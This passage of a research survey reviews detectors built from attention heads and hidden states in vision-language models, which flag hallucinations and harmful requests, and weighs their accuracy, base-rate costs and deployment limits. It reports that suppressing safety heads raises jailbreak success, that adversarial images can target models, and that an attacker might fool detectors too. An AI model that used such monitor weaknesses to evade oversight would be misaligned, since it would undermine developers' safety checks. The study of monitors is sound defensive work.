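A detector trained on MM-SafetyBench still reached 88.6% on VLGuard, so it had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. This transfer worked best with about 16 to 40 heads, and much better with safety heads than random ones. Adding more heads kept improving accuracy on MM-SafetyBench, so a developer who chose the number of heads using only that benchmark would have chosen too many.

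A ten-point loss on new data is small compared with the losses reported for text models. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests and found accuracies above 98% on data like the training data, but 15 to 99 points lower on other datasets. Still, 88.6% accuracy is too low for routine use. If the error rate were the same for harmful and harmless requests, and 1% of requests were harmful, only about 7% of flagged requests would be harmful.

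The safety heads also illustrate the difference between a head's attention and its output. *Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) found that VLMs attend only weakly to unsafe text inside a picture when the question looks innocent. But on MM-SafetyBench, one of that paper's test sets, the outputs of Zheng and colleagues' safety heads separated harmful requests from harmless ones. An auditor therefore shouldn't conclude that the model did not process a piece of text just because that region is dim on an attention map.

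Zheng and colleagues also argue that these heads protect the model. Suppressing 32 of them lowered LLaVA's refusal rate on harmful requests by 15%, with almost no effect on its general abilities. On another set of attacks, suppressing 32 heads raised the success rate from 65.1% to 69.9%, and suppressing 64 raised it to 93.4%. The paper sometimes describes the refusal rate as rising when heads are suppressed, which contradicts its conclusion, but the figures for the second set of attacks support the protective role.

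### Detecting hallucinations from each head's attention

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, built a hallucination detector from a few numbers per head. For each word the model writes, they add up the head's attention to four groups of tokens: the system prompt, the image, the user's text and the model's own text so far. They then compare each share with its usual value:

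$$r_{h,s} = \frac{\pi_{h,s} - \mu_{h,s}}{\sigma_{h,s}}$$

Here π<sub>h,s</sub> is the share of its attention that head h gives to group s, and μ<sub>h,s</sub> and σ<sub>h,s</sub> are that share's mean and standard deviation over words that the image supports. If a head usually gives the image 0.40 of its attention, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and gives it 0.25 at the word "elephant", the deviation is −3. A linear classifier combines the deviations of all the heads. The final version uses ratios between the shares, which gives nearly the same accuracy.

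The AUROC averaged 0.932 across six VLMs and four tests, 0.042 higher than a linear probe on the last hidden state. The next table gives AUROCs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. M-HalDetect consists of descriptions in which experts marked the unsupported passages.

| Test | Last hidden state | Attention shares, averaged over each layer | Attention shares, each head |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, yes-or-no questions | 0.952 | 0.950 | 0.971 |
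| AMBER, yes-or-no questions | 0.971 | 0.928 | 0.981 |
| M-HalDetect, descriptions | 0.763 | 0.780 | 0.851 |
| COCO, descriptions | 0.884 | 0.827 | 0.926 |

Keeping the heads separate improved the detector in all six models, so averaging discards useful information about errors. The last column uses the raw shares, but subtracting each head's usual value and dividing by its standard deviation changed these results by at most 0.0001. Describing hallucination as heads departing from their usual roles may be helpful, but the detector works just as well without measuring those departures.

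The comparison with hidden states also favours heads less than it seems to, because the last layer is a weak baseline. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, a linear probe on the last layer did far worse than the best hidden-state probe.

The yes-or-no results don't measure how well the detector finds the model's own mistakes. Wang and colleagues supplied both "Yes" and "No" as the answer to each question and had the detector identify the wrong one. A VLM usually assigns the right answer a higher probability, and in LLaVA-1.5-7B that probability alone had an AUROC of 0.933 on POPE. A better test is to reverse the model's actual answer whenever the detector flags it. This raised LLaVA's accuracy from 86.4% to 89.3% on POPE and from 83.5% to 91.3% on AMBER, reducing errors by about a fifth on POPE and almost half on AMBER. Accuracy barely improved on POPE's hardest questions.

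Although an AUROC of 0.932 is high, a monitor with that AUROC would also perform much worse than the one in the base-rate example. If the scores of good and bad outputs are normally distributed with the same spread, catching 95% of bad outputs while flagging 5% of good ones requires an AUROC of 0.99. With an AUROC of 0.932, a monitor that catches 95% of bad outputs flags about 32% of good ones. About 43% of its alarms would be correct if 20% of outputs were bad, and about 3% if 1% were bad.

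Wang and colleagues trained and tested each detector on different pictures from the same benchmark. Their analysis suggests that transferring a detector to another benchmark could be difficult, because the link between image attention and hallucination reverses between POPE and COCO descriptions. They also say they cannot tell whether the changes in attention cause hallucinations, result from them or are part of an attempt to correct them.

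### Word position as a shortcut

VLMs hallucinate more toward the end of a description, so a detector can score well just by rating later words as more likely to be hallucinated. Chen and colleagues tested this on descriptions from six models. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Attention to the image | 0.813 |
| Attention to the model's earlier text | 0.812 |
| Word's position divided by description length | 0.805 |
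| Word's position | 0.797 |
| Model's probability for the word | 0.703 |

Position alone is almost as good as the two attention scores, and it requires no access to the model. This is partly because each head divides its attention among more text tokens as the text grows, so the image tends to get less.

To test whether the scores depend on position, they took objects mentioned in the fifth sentence of a description or later and deleted all the preceding sentences. In a second version, they replaced those sentences with text that gave no information about the picture, which left the object's position almost unchanged. By comparing the two versions in LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attributed to position about 93% of the drop in the image-attention score and 98% of the drop in the score for attention to earlier text. They also report a prompt for which such detectors perform little better than chance.

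These scores combine the attention of many heads, so the result doesn't apply directly to detectors that treat heads separately. For COCO descriptions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, position alone scored 0.834 in Chen and colleagues' data, well below the 0.926 that Wang and colleagues obtained from individual heads. But the two studies used different samples, and Wang and colleagues did not compare their detector with position. Position is an easy baseline to add, and any study of hallucination in longer texts should include it.

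### Detecting hallucinations from head outputs

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, used the outputs of all heads instead of their attention. Their neural network compresses these outputs into 256 numbers, and training penalizes it for keeping more information than the prediction needs. To test robustness, they rotated or blurred the test pictures, or changed their brightness, without retraining the detector. DHCP, in the second row, is an earlier detector based on attention patterns. The AUROCs are for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

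| Detector | POPE, original pictures | POPE, altered pictures | COCO, original pictures | COCO, altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last hidden state | 0.947 | 0.769 | 0.723 | 0.632 |
| DHCP | 0.949 | 0.848 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| VIB-Probe | 0.965 | 0.888 | 0.752 | 0.738 |

The head-based detector lost much less performance than the hidden-state probe. It also transferred better when trained on one part of POPE and tested on other benchmarks. But the penalty seems to account for most of this advantage. Without the penalty, the detector's performance fell to about the level of the hidden-state probe, even though the network still used the outputs of all the heads. Training a hidden-state probe with the same penalty would show whether the heads add anything beyond the effect of the penalty.

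Results from different papers are not comparable, even for detectors with the same name. On AMBER with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a probe on the last hidden state scored 0.775 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments and 0.971 in Wang and colleagues'. VIB-Probe scored 0.752 on COCO descriptions in its own paper and 0.910 in the later paper.

Miyazato, Kitada and Harada (2026), in *EnsemHalDet*, made a fairer comparison. They trained the same kind of logistic regression on each head's output and on each layer's hidden state, then used separate examples to rank the detectors and to choose a combination of up to ten. They tested these combinations on two collections of questions about pictures:

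| Questions and model | Heads | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG-MM, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.843 | 0.860 | 0.849 |
| CRAG-MM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.871 | 0.864 | 0.874 |
| CRAG-MM, Pixtral-12B | 0.800 | 0.817 | 0.818 |
| MMMU-Pro, Llama-3.2-11B | 0.857 | 0.860 | 0.854 |
| MMMU-Pro, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.740 | 0.762 | 0.748 |
| MMMU-Pro, Pixtral-12B | 0.802 | 0.826 | 0.802 |

Hidden states did better than heads in five of the six comparisons, but by at most 0.024. Results varied by about that much between repeated runs, and the test sets contained only about 390 and 170 questions. Using both signals gave the best result twice, by 0.003 or less. So there is little reason to prefer heads when the classifier and selection procedure are the same.

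### Running a monitor in practice

Outsiders can't run any of these detectors on a closed commercial model without the developer's cooperation. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) adds that tools for studying internal mechanisms are very expensive to use on the largest models, which largely restricts such work to industrial laboratories. The detectors in this section come from models with about 4 to 13 billion parameters, and their error rates may not hold for much larger ones.

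Even a developer with full access may not have the attention weights. Fast attention code computes them in small blocks and discards them, because storing them takes too much memory. For a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-VL-8B produce about 18 billion weights, or 37 gigabytes at two bytes each. Selecting heads by their attention, as Sun and colleagues do, requires these full maps or a slower calculation of the necessary parts. A running monitor needs only the weights for the token it is checking, about 4.6 million numbers, and can recompute them from the token's queries and the stored keys. Detectors that use head outputs, such as VIB-Probe and the safety-head detector, don't have this problem because fast code still produces those outputs.

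Some newer models have fewer suitable heads. In Qwen3.5-9B, only 8 of the 32 layers use ordinary attention, so Wang and colleagues had only 128 heads to use. Their detector still did best on yes-or-no questions, but on COCO descriptions the probe on the last hidden state scored higher, at 0.973 against 0.960.

Retraining can change the heads that a monitor relies on. After additional safety training, LLaVA refused 81.3% of harmful requests, up from 41.9%, and had more safety heads. Moving to a larger model from the same family also requires a new search for heads. Sun and colleagues found their retrieval heads scattered over the middle layers of Qwen3-VL-4B but concentrated around layers 44 to 56 in the 32B version.

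Retraining the detector may take few labels. With 50 examples of each kind, Wang and colleagues' detector reached an AUROC of 0.936 on POPE, compared with 0.969 when trained on the full set. Checking that the false-alarm rate is low takes many more labels. At a rate of 1%, 200 good examples would produce only two false alarms on average, too few to reliably distinguish 1% from 3%.

Deliberately misleading inputs are a further problem. Zheng and colleagues tested their detector on pictures with barely visible changes designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. The detector reduced one attack's success rate from 66.2% to 1.3%, and reduced that of another, which was not used in its training, from 65.1% to 7.3%. However, these pictures targeted only the model, and an attacker who knew about the detector could try to mislead both. Explanation maps meant for human reviewers have a similar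 weakness. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, presented at ICML 2026, reports, mainly for models based on the image-text encoder CLIP, that such maps can change while the prediction stays the same.

### What heads can add to human review and audits

An attention map might help reviewers catch more of a model's mistakes, or it might lead them to trust wrong answers more because the map looks sensible. Agarwal gives the example of a model that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and a written report. The model may have based its diagnosis on the words "common cold" in the report and ignored the X-ray, even though a heatmap over the lungs and highlighted symptoms in the text suggest that it used both. This example is hypothetical and doesn't measure how often doctors are misled.

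An experiment could measure this by giving some reviewers only the answers, others the answers with the real maps, and others the answers with maps from unrelated questions. It would have to count both the errors reviewers catch and the correct answers they reject, since a map that makes people suspicious of everything would otherwise look helpful. It should also include mistakes the model makes while attending to the right object, such as the dog with the collar, because a map is most likely to reassure people wrongly in those cases.

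In an audit, heads are most useful for finding out why a known failure occurs. If a medical model gives the same diagnosis whichever X-ray it receives, an auditor can detect this by swapping the X-rays, without access to the model's internals. The finding that LLaVA-RAD hardly used its images also came from examining its answers. Once the failure is known, patching selected heads could show whether the model fails to retrieve the visual information or retrieves it and doesn't use it. The developer could use that result to decide what to repair, and the auditor could check whether the repair affected the right step.

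The number of safety heads is less useful to an auditor. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, adding image input to a text model reduced both the number of safety heads and the refusal rate, while safety training raised both. This pattern is suggestive, but it comes from too few versions of one model to make the count a reliable measure. An auditor can also measure the refusal rate directly.

When a developer cites internal evidence in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, readers should check which internal signals the evidence comes from and whether the tests included images. A probe can use the residual stream without identifying any head, and one that works on text may fail on a harmful request inside a picture. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites a paper on probes for Google's commercial models, *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels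 and colleagues (2026).

### Heads alone or together with other signals

Hidden states are usually a better starting point than heads. They require no search through a thousand heads, are available with fast attention code, and did slightly better in the fairest comparison. Behavioural signals, such as agreement among several sampled answers, work even on closed models but require extra runs. A head-based monitor therefore has to improve on both to justify its added complexity.

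Some evidence suggests that combining attention with other signals improves hallucination detection. *CrossHallu* (2026), a study of text models, compared hidden states, attention and word probabilities as signals of hallucination and found the combination the most reliable. Hidden states were strong within one language, but attention and probabilities matched or beat them more often when the researchers tested the detectors across languages. Chen and colleagues found that adding weak signals based on the model's output probabilities to stronger internal ones improved detection by a relative 7.6%. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) combines attention with a behavioural check that measures how the answer's probability changes under masking.

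A second signal helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two monitors each catch 95% of bad outputs and wrongly flag 5% of good ones, and the system raises an alarm only when both flag an output. If their errors are independent, together they catch about 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flag only 0.25% of good ones. If 1% of outputs are bad, 78% of alarms would then be correct, compared with 16% for one monitor alone. If both monitors always err on the same outputs, the share of correct alarms stays at 16%.

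Heads and hidden states come from the same run of the model, and every head's output goes into the hidden state, so monitors based on them probably make many of the same errors. This may be why combining them helped so little in Miyazato and colleagues' experiments. A head-based monitor is more likely to be worth adding to a behavioural check, whose errors have partly different causes. A developer would first need to compare the false alarms from both on the same new data.
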